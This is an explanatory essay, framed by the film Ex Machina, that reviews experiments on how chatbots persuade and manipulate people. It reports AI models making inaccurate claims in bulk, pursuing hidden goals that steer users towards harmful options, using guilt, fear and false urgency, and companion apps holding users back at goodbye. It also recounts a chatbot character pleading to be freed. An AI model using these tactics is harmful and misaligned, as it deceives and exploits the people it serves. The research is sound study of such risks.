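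The researchers tried two forms of persuasion training. Training models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations made no detectable difference. In the second method, a separate model trained on 56,283 conversations chose the most promising of at least 12 draft replies at each turn. This raised a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about six points to about nine, level with the older GPT-4o. Someone who cannot afford a leading model, or whose requests it would refuse, could therefore get similar results from a small one.

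*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) casts some doubt on the three-point advantage that conversation had over a written message. It found that messages designed to use interaction to make people think were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. But this study was much smaller and could more easily have missed a difference of that size.

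### More facts, less accuracy

To find out why the factual instruction worked, Hackenburg and colleagues used GPT-4o to pick out the 466,769 checkable claims in more than 91,000 conversations. Instructions that produced more claims also persuaded more people, and each additional claim was associated with a gain of 0.3 points. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts, and fewer than 10 under the other instructions.

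The number of claims accounted for 44% of the differences in persuasiveness across all the versions the researchers tested, and 75% among commercial models. This is good evidence that information matters, but the researchers randomised the instructions, not the number of claims. An instruction to use evidence may also make a chatbot sound more expert or stay on the subject, which could also affect persuasion.

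A model with web access then scored each claim for accuracy from 0 to 100. Its scores agreed well with those of two professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of the claims scored above 50. But the changes that made chatbots more persuasive usually made them less accurate. The factual instruction lowered the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62% for the newer GPT-4o. For GPT-4.5, it lowered the share from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. Choosing replies for their predicted persuasiveness lowered accuracy by about two percentage points in open models.

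The evidence suggests that false claims are a by-product of a model producing claims in bulk, not that they persuade better than true ones. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to make things up, it made slightly more false claims than under the ordinary factual instruction but was no more persuasive. False claims also did not predict extra persuasion once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Training on successful conversations raised accuracy by about five percentage points without making the models less persuasive.

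The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy is clearest in extreme cases. Hackenburg and colleagues selected the 500 conversations they expected to be most persuasive, based on the model, instructions and training. These shifted people's views by 15.9 points on average. They contained about 22 claims each, and nearly 30% of those claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% across all conversations.

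*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) found much the same in experiments during the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections, and on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelics. Conversations of three to five rounds shifted voters' preferences by more than political advertising usually does. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the effect appeared stronger on people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate, and that factual arguments worked better than talk about personality. The chatbots also made false claims, despite instructions to be truthful.

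Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia. This makes it hard to call the attempt manipulation on the hidden-influence account, even though it worked. But participants did not know which claims were false. Nature Asia also quotes Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, who wrote a commentary on the study, warning that a model may have more information about one side than the other and so spread its errors unevenly.

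### Quiz partners who lie

None of this shows whether a model persuades better than a person would. For years, models seemed no more persuasive than people. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a review by Huang and Wang of 121 experiments with 53,977 people, in which AI and humans were about equally good at changing attitudes and behaviour. The review dates from 2023, so it mostly covers systems much weaker than current chatbots.

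Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, used a quiz because its questions had right answers, which allowed them to test lying. They recruited 888 people to answer ten two-option questions and paid them for correct answers. Most had a chat partner, either a person or Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the partner to argue for the right or wrong answer. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they argued for.

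| Chat partner | Correct answers when the partner argued for the right answer | Correct answers when the partner argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Claude helped people more than human partners did when it told the truth, and misled them more when it lied. Even so, quiz takers rejected the wrong answer more often than they accepted it.

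On the first question of the quiz, people followed Claude's suggestion about 13 percentage points more often than they followed a human's, and the gap shrank by about one point with each further question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. When quiz takers stayed at least 80% sure of the right answer while Claude argued against it, they followed its suggestions 60.5% of the time afterwards, down from 72.6%. Quiz takers with human partners showed no such drop in the same situation.

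The result may also depend on the model. In a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3, people followed its suggestions about as often overall as they followed a human partner's, but it was better than humans at persuading people of wrong answers. This comparison is weaker because the human results came from the earlier experiment.

Human partners wrote about 14 words per chat, compared with Claude's 70, and 14 words leave little room for an argument. They had a financial incentive to persuade but no particular skill at it. A harder test would use people who persuade professionally or competitively.

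### World champions and professional fundraisers

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran that test in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The work came largely from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. It covers 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who were not told whether they were talking to a human or a machine. Most of the experiments concerned ten UK policy questions. The researchers used several leading models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and instructed them to provide information, the approach that had worked best before.

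The weakest human opponents were 132 ordinary members of an online panel. The researchers also ran a three-week tournament in which 1,154 panel members competed to persuade strangers, and 87 of the top performers went on to face the AI. The third group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four former world champions. The debaters voted on which policy positions everyone would argue, received them three weeks ahead and did about eight hours of paid research. Finally, the researchers hired 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm at £140 an hour. The typical canvasser had held about 10,000 canvassing conversations.

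The best performers among the tournament winners, the debaters and the canvassers each won £1,000, with smaller prizes for second to fourth place. Tournament winners and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation, which averaged about £8 and was higher the better they did relative to the AI.

| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved people | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary panel members | 4.7 | 8.2 |
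| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The AI moved people by about 13 points, more than any group of human persuaders did. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

One person could be far more persuasive than their group's average, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of each panel member, tournament winner and debater. The most persuasive moved people by 9.9 points, four fewer than the AI. The method pulls extreme scores towards the group's average, so it could understate the effect of an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scores were significantly above the AI's, fewer than the about 16 expected by chance alone.

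The researchers then tried to make the debaters more persuasive. Forty-three of them came back for two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had shifted the other person, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by only one point, which could easily be chance. The AI led them by 4.1 points after coaching, compared with 6.0 before, when counting only the AI conversations from the same experiment.

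### What happens when the AI has to slow down

A debater typically took about a minute and a half to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test how much speed and length mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep to roughly 55 words. The AI's lead over the coached debaters fell to an estimated zero, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. Conversations with the slowed AI went on for as many turns as before, so the AI did not lose its lead because people left early.

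The researchers think speed gives the AI its advantage by letting it make more claims. The unrestricted AI made about 37 claims per conversation, and the slowed one made about 12. People who talked to the slowed AI rated its arguments about 12 points lower out of 100, and their ratings of how much they had learned were lower by a similar amount. They also felt less understood and enjoyed the conversation less, but those ratings fell only about half as far. Across the human and AI groups, the number of claims predicted persuasiveness very well. Once the researchers accounted for the number of claims, they could no longer detect a separate advantage for the AI.

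The number of claims is probably not the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 54% more claims, an increase of only 1.6, which implies fewer than five per conversation. The slowed AI made more than twice as many but was only as persuasive as they were. The debaters may have chosen better arguments, or people may have liked them more. The restriction also changed both length and speed, so the experiment cannot show which mattered more.

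Some of the rules favoured the faster writer. Nobody could paste text into the chat, and human persuaders could not start typing until the other person had replied. These rules kept the persuaders from using AI-written messages, but a real campaigner might close some of the gap by pasting in prepared answers.

Liu and colleagues had suggested a different reason for Claude's success in the quiz. Claude used more words of total certainty, such as "completely", and those words were associated with greater compliance. But in the comparison with experts, the AI used fewer such words than its human opponents and still won, so that comparison does not support this as a general explanation.

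Nobody has established why more claims persuade more people. Each claim might add a little to the case. A longer list is also more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular listener. Or people may take the length of the list as a sign that the case is strong, without weighing the claims themselves. The first two explanations involve responding to reasons, while the third is closer to manipulation because almost any long list would have the same effect.

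People were poor at telling true claims from false ones. Whether they felt that their AI partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05), and they felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones. Few people could check 37 claims in a quarter of an hour, so it is hard to call this rational persuasion. An honest model could still inform people well, but they would have to rely on its developers to make sure it was honest.

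### Getting people to act

Ava needs Caleb to act, and changing someone's opinion does not always change what they do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested this with 14,779 UK adults and eight real petitions, on issues such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To sign after the conversation, participants went to a separate website, gave their name and email address, and agreed to receive updates from the organisation behind the petition. The persuasive conversation raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, compared with a neutral chat.

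In the second experiment, the researchers compared eight strategies. Facts about the issue, which usually have an advantage, were among the best at changing attitudes but the worst at producing signatures, with a gain of 16.2 percentage points. Helping people plan when and how they would act gained 21.2 points, starting with small requests and building up gained 20.6, and a model free to combine all the strategies gained 23.7. The strategies that changed attitudes the most were not the ones that produced the most signatures, though with only eight strategies and fairly similar results, a modest link would be hard to detect.

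The two effects also seemed to fall on different people. Attitudes changed mostly among those who did not already support the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. Caleb resembles the existing supporters. By the time he reprogrammes the doors, he already pities Ava and distrusts Nathan, and he needs a reason to act more than he needs new arguments.

The AI also raised more money than the experts. Hackenburg and colleagues gave people a £1 bonus and let them donate any part of it to Save the Children after a conversation with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 professional canvassers. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the AI by 21.3p, more than three times as much. That ratio is uncertain because the canvassers'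 true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5p to 11.6p. The AI's lead of 14.7p is better established, with an interval from 11.3p to 18.1p.

The researchers instructed the AI to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. But they did not repeat this experiment with a slowed AI, so it is unclear whether the amount of information explains its lead over the canvassers. Donors and non-donors also rated their partners on a range of qualities, and the AI scored higher than the canvassers on all of them, including empathy. Giving away part of an unexpected £1 is a much smaller step than defying an employer, as Caleb does.

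### How long the effects last

Hackenburg and colleagues asked participants for their opinions again a month after the first of the *Science* experiments. Between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's original effect remained. In the election experiments by Lin and colleagues, about a third of the effect remained after more than a month.

The longest follow-up was in the comparison with experts, where 2,782 people rated the policy questions again five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI was still 1.5 points ahead. In the donation experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues offered people another £1 about four and a half months later. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on how much people gave this time.

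Most of the effect of a single conversation wears off within months. The remaining effect suggests that some people really changed their minds, since someone who only wanted to please the researchers would have little reason to keep it up for so long. A persuader who needs a signature, a donation or an unlocked door may not need the effect to last past that day.

### Why Ava persuades differently

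Ava mostly doesn't use the advantage that these experiments measured, since she talks at a human pace and makes few factual claims. Real models held to a similar pace did about as well as highly trained debaters, so a slow machine can still persuade well. But the models and debaters were arguing about public policy, while Ava asks Caleb about his family, dresses up for him and tells him that she wants to be with him.

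Ava's most important factual claim is that Nathan is not Caleb's friend. She makes it in a sentence or two, and Caleb then finds the evidence in Nathan's recordings. One claim like that can have more effect than 37 claims about tax or immigration, because it changes whom Caleb trusts.

Some evidence suggests that warmth would not have worked better in the experiments. In 71% of the human conversations about policy, the persuaders said they relied more on stories, the other person's values or sympathetic listening than on facts. Hackenburg and colleagues found these conversations no more persuasive than those that relied mainly on facts. But the persuaders chose their own approach, so the comparison is not a fair test of whether warmth works better.

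They also had only about 14 minutes with each person. Hackenburg and colleagues note that everyone in their experiments was talking to a stranger, and that messages from someone a person already knows can be unusually effective. Ava and Caleb have been meeting for days when she begs him for help.

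## Whether guilt, fear and other emotional pressure work

Ava makes Caleb afraid for her and lets him feel that her survival depends on him. The experiments on political persuasion mostly left out this kind of pressure. To find out whether a chatbot could influence people this way, researchers need to know both how often it tries such tactics (its propensity) and how often people change their beliefs or behaviour afterwards (its efficacy), because a chatbot could try them often without changing anyone's mind.

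### Gemini under orders to manipulate

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (March 2026), Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both for the language model Gemini 3 Pro. They recruited 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India and gave each a decision about public policy, money or health. The policy questions included whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance study, people divided an imaginary £1,000, or a local equivalent, between a stable fund and a risky one. In the health study, they chose between two invented supplements. In one example, the choice was between a sleeping tablet that works within 20 minutes but can leave people groggy and a slower one with few side effects.

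The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three conditions. In the first, Gemini had secret instructions to promote one option and to use manipulative cues. In the second, it had a secret goal but no instruction to use the cues, and the researchers told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. In the third, people talked to no AI and read flip cards that also favoured one option.

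The researchers checked whether Gemini used any of eight cues: appealing to guilt, appealing to fear, making false promises, creating false urgency, pressing someone to conform to a group, maligning a group of outsiders, making someone doubt the people and institutions around them, and making someone doubt their own perception and memory. Ava's warning to Caleb about Nathan would probably count as making him doubt the people around him, even though the warning is true.

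In the policy conversations, 30.3% of Gemini's replies contained at least one cue when its instructions called for them, and 8.8% did when it had only the hidden goal. Appeals to fear, attacks on outsiders and appeals to guilt were the most common. The effects on people differed much less. In the table, "switched sides" means that someone who had leaned the other way ended up preferring the option that Gemini or the cards promoted:

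| Outcome | Flip cards | Hidden goal only | Hidden goal and orders to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Switched sides on the funds | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Switched sides on the supplements | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave some of their bonus to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Staked some of their bonus on their investment plan | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Gave up some of their bonus to try the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

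On policy and finance, both versions of Gemini changed more minds than the cards did. The odds ratio for switching sides on a policy, compared with the cards, was 1.83 when Gemini had only the hidden goal and 2.10 when it was also told to manipulate. Each estimate lies well inside the other's confidence interval. In finance, people who talked to either version were also more willing to stake real money on their plan, but the differences in donations and supplement trials could easily be chance.

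Akbulut and colleagues compared the two versions of Gemini on twelve outcomes, four in each subject, and found a reliable difference on three. Gemini was better at strengthening people's existing preferences about funds and supplements, and at changing their minds about supplements, when it was ordered to manipulate them. The orders had no detectable effect on what people did, only on the preferences they stated.

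The study could still have missed a small benefit. Gemini did at least as well on all twelve outcomes when ordered to manipulate, and slightly better on nearly all of them, though these results partly overlap because the same people contribute to several. The cues seem very unlikely to have accounted for much of the persuasion, at least for policy, since more than tripling their number left the results almost unchanged.

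The health results are harder to interpret. With only a hidden goal, Gemini was no better than the cards at changing people's minds and worse at strengthening the preferences they already had. The cards were unusually effective on health, perhaps because they were presented as reviews from other users. Gemini's built-in caution about health may also have made it dull. People found it repetitive and rated its knowledge at 2.8 out of 5, compared with 4.3 on policy. The rating rose to 3.3 when Gemini was told to manipulate, so the orders may have helped by making it livelier. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so the results can't show whether guilt or fear were responsible for any improvement on health.

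Another language model did the counting. It agreed with experts on clear examples about 95% of the time, but two people judged it right on only 57% of a set of difficult ones. The experts and ordinary readers also disagreed with each other on difficult cases. The gap between 30.3% and 8.8% is too large for such errors to explain, but both figures are approximate.

Participants hardly seemed to notice the pressure. In the policy study, they rated both versions of Gemini as equally helpful. They rated the version instructed to manipulate as only slightly less balanced, at 3.5 out of 5 compared with 3.7 for the other.

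Indian participants were less likely than British or American participants to become more convinced of their views on policy and health, but more likely to commit money or agree to a further step. This comparison combines people who talked to Gemini with people who read the cards, so it may reflect how readily people in each country sign and donate rather than how easily an AI can influence them.

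### Why fear and guilt went with less change

Akbulut and colleagues also compared individual policy conversations. People were more likely to move toward Gemini's position when it had maligned outsiders or cast doubt on the user's surroundings, and less likely when it had appealed to fear or guilt.

Appeals to fear and guilt could be linked to less persuasion without backfiring, because Gemini chose when to use each cue and could base that choice on how the conversation was going. If it used ordinary arguments first and turned to fear only when someone rejected them, the people who met appeals to fear would be mostly the stubborn ones, and few of them would change their minds even if fear helped a little. Similarly, intensive care units have high death rates because they treat the sickest patients.

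The same problem affects the cues that seemed to work. Gemini might have maligned outsiders mainly when talking to people who had already complained about them and partly agreed. The topic could matter too. A debate about tax breaks for private schools invites more attacks on the wealthy than a debate about railways does, and people may be easier to persuade on one of those subjects. The researchers also looked at many correlations without adjusting for the chance that some would appear by luck, and they revised the results after finding an error in how they had filtered the data.

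A better test would randomly assign the kind of pressure each person meets. Asif, Rosales Laguan and colleagues (2026) came closer in *When LLMs Manipulate*. They gave 120 people twelve tasks with AI answers that were either neutral or framed to apply a particular pressure, such as expert authority or emotional urgency. On an index of "behavioural vulnerability" from 0 to 1, authority scored 0.58, emotional urgency 0.53 and neutral answers 0.22.

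These scores are weaker evidence that emotional pressure works than they seem, because the index combines how often people complied, how badly they judged the AI's trustworthiness and how emotionally they reacted. A message that upset people without changing what they did would still raise the score. The participants also came from academic mailing lists and online professional groups, so they may not resemble the public. It is still unknown whether an appeal to fear or guilt changes what people believe.

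### Advisers with a hidden goal

Both versions of Gemini secretly favoured one option, which is enough for manipulation on the hidden-influence account. Having such a goal also seems to produce cues without any instruction to use them. In a separate set of conversations with simulated participants, Akbulut and colleagues found cues in 22.3% of replies when Gemini had only a hidden goal, and in 1.9% when it was asked to help the person decide. Comparing the two versions therefore shows the difference between heavier and lighter manipulation, not between manipulation and honest advice.

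*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared hidden goals with honest advice. Its 233 participants imagined making either financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, such as buying a product that did not exist or blaming oneself. Participants rated the options before and after talking to one of three chatbots. One tried to serve their interests, another secretly tried to steer them towards a harmful option, and the third had a hidden goal and a set of psychological tactics for reaching it.

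In the emotional scenarios, people switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the chatbot had only a hidden goal, 41.5% when it also had the added tactics, and 12.8% with the honest chatbot. In the financial scenarios, the rate was about 60% for both manipulative chatbots. For the honest chatbot, the article reports 35.8% in its summary and 28.3% in its results, both well below 60%.

The added tactics did not produce more harmful switches, much as the extra cues had made little difference for Gemini. But this was a weak test of guilt, because the chatbot chose its own tactics and used guilt in only 5.1% of its replies in emotional scenarios and 2.4% in financial ones. It more often tried to make people feel good, in 45.8% and 29.8% of replies. The tactics also made the chatbot easier to catch in the financial scenarios, where 28.9% of people mentioned signs of an ulterior motive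 without being asked, compared with 13.2% when it had only the hidden goal. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than one in ten did, with or without the tactics.

Some of the gap comes from good advice rather than manipulation. The honest chatbot moved people to the best option in 31.7% of financial cases. Sabour and colleagues had no group that decided alone, so their comparison measures the difference between a helpful adviser and a harmful one. In the Google study, the flip cards were as one-sided as Gemini, so the comparison mainly measures the effect of having a conversation. Sabour and colleagues also used imaginary choices, and people may follow an adviser more readily when a mistake has no real consequences.

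In *The Hidden Puppet Master*, Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026) studied 1,035 people in the US and UK who brought everyday questions to GPT-4o. Some versions of the model had a harmful hidden goal, others had a benevolent one, and others had none. For someone who said they felt lonely, the harmful goal was to make them more dependent on the AI. The researchers then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion. The scores were unrelated to how far people's beliefs had moved.

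That fits the gap between propensity and efficacy in the Google study, but Shen and colleagues measured the size of each shift regardless of direction, so a person who moved away from the chatbot's suggestion counted the same as one who moved toward it. A method that correctly detected pressure could therefore look useless if the pressure repelled some people as much as it persuaded others. When the researchers asked language models to predict the shifts directly, the predictions correlated with the real shifts at roughly 0.3 to 0.5.

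None of these three studies included a chatbot that argued openly for the same goal, so their results can't show how much of the chatbots' influence depended on secrecy and how much on people's ordinary willingness to take advice.

### Simulated victims

Experiments on people are slow, and researchers cannot ethically do participants real harm, so many benchmarks of manipulation use a second language model as the target. In *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), GPT-4o played a person with specified psychological weaknesses in 1,000 situations, from asking for emotional support to planning a career. Thirteen models took turns as the assistant, each with an objective hidden from the simulated person. Another copy of GPT-4o scored every conversation from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulative strategies.

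Four models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, averaged more than 30 out of a possible 150 points for manipulation. They were among the most capable models in the test, but GPT-5.4 was about as capable and scored lower, so more capable models are not necessarily more manipulative. The models often flattered the user or concealed their aims, but none flatly denied a fact in 13,000 conversations.

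Emotional blackmail appeared very effective in this benchmark, with the strongest link of any strategy to the simulated person giving in (a correlation of −0.81 with the resistance score). In Google's study of real people, the correlation for guilt went in the opposite direction. The difference may well arise because a model playing someone with a fear of abandonment will tend to give in when the assistant presses on that fear, as the role requires. The AI judge also scored both manipulation and resistance, so it could have given a conversation a lower resistance score just because it looked manipulative.

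When told to manipulate, Gemini also used manipulative cues about twice as often with simulated people (64.5% of replies) as with real participants. Benchmarks like CogManip can help show which models manipulate most readily, but they are a poor guide to what works on people.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion chatbot companies make money from subscriptions, advertisements and paid extras, so they gain when users stay longer, whatever those users come to believe. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what happens when users try to leave. In the records of three chatbots, people said goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, and in more than half of some of the longest ones. These goodbyes often give a chatbot a clear signal that the user is about to leave.

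The researchers had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times for each of six apps. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of the replies used what they classed as emotional manipulation. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz, with Replika at 31% and Character.ai at 26.5%. The sixth app, a wellness companion called Flourish, never used it.

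About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. Human friends say this too, and readers who find it harmless will think the 37.4% figure is too high. It is harder to excuse the roughly one-fifth that implied leaving would hurt the chatbot, or the 13% that described holding the user back or refusing to let them go. The manipulative replies came after only four exchanges, so they did not depend on a long relationship.

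De Freitas and colleagues then tested the tactics on 1,161 people. Each person chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie, sent a goodbye message and received one of six replies. They could then leave or carry on for up to ten minutes:

| Jessie's reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Further messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes the person a calm day | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
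| Pleads that it exists only for them | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Protests that they were just getting to know each other | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Complains that it never got an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretends to grab the person's arm and forbids them to go | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Mentions that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

All five tactics kept people longer than the calm goodbye. The researchers report an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, but most people who received the calm goodbye left almost at once, so even a little extra conversation is a large multiple. The best tactic added about 80 seconds, some of it almost automatically, since anyone who wants to hear the "one more thing" has to ask for it and read the answer.

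The plea that Jessie existed only for the user kept people in the conversation for the shortest time of the five tactics, and guilt does not seem to be why they stayed. Participants rated how much guilt, anger, curiosity and interest in continuing for fun they had felt after Jessie's reply. The researchers then checked whether each tactic raised a feeling and whether people who felt it more also stayed longer or wrote more. Curiosity helped to explain why the hint about one more thing worked. Anger helped to explain the extra messages after all five tactics, but not the extra time, which suggests that people sent short, irritated replies. Neither guilt nor enjoyment helped to explain the effect of any tactic. But people gave these ratings after the conversation had ended, and the researchers did not assign feelings at random, so the explanation is less certain than the effect itself.

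Many people were also being polite. The researchers read 250 conversations in which someone had written back. About three-quarters of these people repeated that they were leaving, and over 40% answered courteously. When Jessie forbade one person to go, they offered to come back after eight that evening. About a third of those who got the arm-grabbing reply reacted with discomfort or hostility, compared with 4% of those who got the hint.

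In another experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after fifteen. The hint also annoyed people the least. When another 1,137 people read one of the exchanges and imagined using the app, their wish to stop using it averaged 74 out of 100 for the arm-grabbing, 70 for the plea and 43 for the hint. The hint's score was about the same as that of a neutral goodbye, even though people rated the hint as more manipulative. A company that chose between these replies by how long people stayed and how many cancelled would probably settle on the hint, even if nobody there set out to exploit people's curiosity.

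### Getting a reply without changing a mind

Emotional pressure could easily hold someone's attention without changing their opinion. A conversation continues as long as the person replies, and people reply for reasons other than agreement, such as to complain when they are angry or to reassure the speaker out of politeness. Telling someone they should feel guilty for opposing a policy gives them something to respond to but no new reason to support it. It may also make them more wary by reminding them that the speaker wants something from them.

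This would reconcile the Google results with those on companion apps, though no experiment has tested the same message on both outcomes. It would also mean that the danger depends on the goals of the people running the chatbot. Angry replies are of little use to a campaigner who needs votes, but a company that measures success by messages sent still counts them as engagement.

Ava needs Caleb to keep coming back before she can get him to act, and she holds his attention in much the same way as the most effective reply used by AI companions. Her warning about Nathan breaks off when the cameras come back on, so Caleb has to wait for another power cut to learn more. She pleads openly only after he has reprogrammed the doors.

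None of this shows that pleading with Caleb earlier would have failed. De Freitas and colleagues expected guilt to be weak in their experiment because people usually feel it towards someone they are already close to, and their participants had known Jessie for 15 minutes. The participants who talked to Gemini had exchanged only a handful of messages with it. Caleb is much closer to Ava than these participants were to Jessie or Gemini.

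## How people become attached to chatbots

Caleb knows from the first session that Ava is a machine, and he falls for her anyway. People have warmed to much simpler programs. In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a program whose best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. It picked out keywords from what a person typed and used them to ask a question or invite the person to go on. Weizenbaum later wrote that his secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it so that she could talk to it alone.

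In the autumn of 2021 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, began testing whether the company's language model LaMDA produced hateful or discriminatory language. Its replies included statements that it was afraid of being switched off, and Lemoine came to believe that it was sentient, meaning able to feel. When he said so publicly in June 2022, Google replied that the evidence was against him, and it later fired him for breaking its confidentiality rules. LaMDA's statements could not settle whether it was sentient, because people often write about fearing death, and a model trained on their writing can produce similar sentences whether or not it feels anything.

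The secretary presumably did not think ELIZA had feelings, but she still wanted to talk to it in private. Attachment doesn't seem to require a belief that the machine is conscious, although that belief probably strengthens the attachment.

### A programmer and a character called Charlotte

The closest first-person parallel to Caleb is an account that a user called "blaked" posted on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about the dangers of AI. Labenz dates it to January 2023, before the release of GPT-4, in *Mind Hacked by AI*, a podcast episode that includes a reading of the account. Blaked was a software engineer with more than ten years' experience who had studied AI safety. He knew how language models work and thought of them as "stupid autocompletes". He had also seen *Ex Machina* and smiled at how gullible people in such films were.

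One user set up a character named Charlotte, described in one line as an advanced AI offering the ultimate girlfriend experience. He expected flattery but got long conversations about philosophy. The character won him over by recognizing his sarcasm and replying in kind. He talked to it for hours without a break, missed it when he stopped, and within days enjoyed its company more than that of almost anyone he knew.

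His technical knowledge did not protect him, because he decided that Charlotte was a character running on a computer just as he was a character running on a brain, so either both existed or neither did. The character then asked whether it was ethical to keep it confined for his entertainment, and returned to the subject when he avoided it. He told it that he had no access to the model's code, and felt bad about saying so. He began planning to build a version with a better memory, trained on their conversations, and imagined one day putting Charlotte in charge of a far more powerful AI.

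His attachment ended when he restarted the conversation with the same description and the character this time talked cheerfully about manipulating its customers. He later concluded that the model was repeating what popular stories lead people to expect of an AI.

That explanation probably covers the pleas for freedom too. He had asked for an advanced AI in a romantic role, and fiction often features captive machines that long to escape. He also helped shape the Charlotte he fell for, because when a reply made no sense, he had the model write another until he got one he liked. Caleb could not replace Ava's lines this way.

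This is one man's testimony about a few days when he was depressed and had just left a relationship. Another forum member who had long known him vouched for him, but Labenz tried to reach him through the moderators and never heard back. His account shows that someone who understands the technology can become attached to it, though he never did what the character wanted. It doesn't show how often such attachment happens.

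### What makes a chatbot feel like company

People usually become close by taking turns revealing slightly private things. Each responds with interest to what the other reveals, and each round makes the next one easier. Ava starts this process when she complains that Caleb asks all the questions. A chatbot can do this too, but it has no childhood or bad days, so anything of that kind it discloses is made up.

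Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, measured how much users and a chatbot revealed about themselves to each other in a trial by MIT and OpenAI. They asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal topics, impersonal topics or a free choice of topic. People revealed more about themselves in text than by voice. In text, the chatbot also revealed about as much as the user did, as scored by a language model.

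The groups that used voice ended up slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the group that used text, after the researchers adjusted for time spent. Fang and colleagues suggest that people reading text may be free to imagine whatever personality suits them. Typing is also more private than talking aloud. The result is a reason to doubt that Ava needed a voice, a face and a body for someone to become attached to her.

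People also confide in chatbots because they expect no judgement. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes a cycle in which this expectation and the chatbot's affirming replies encourage people to disclose more, which deepens the relationship and their reliance on it.

The effects of a chatbot's constant availability are harder to study, because trials in which people chat for a few minutes a day can't show what happens when somebody chats for hours. The LessWrong author stressed that Charlotte never tired, never answered late and never ended a conversation, which few human friends could match. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, however, participants averaged only 5.3 minutes a day, and the heaviest user averaged under 28.

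### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Most evidence about attachment comes from people who chose to use AI companions, and they may differ from everyone else. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by randomly assigning how friendly each person's chatbot would be. They recruited 2,028 UK adults, chosen to resemble the population, who talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

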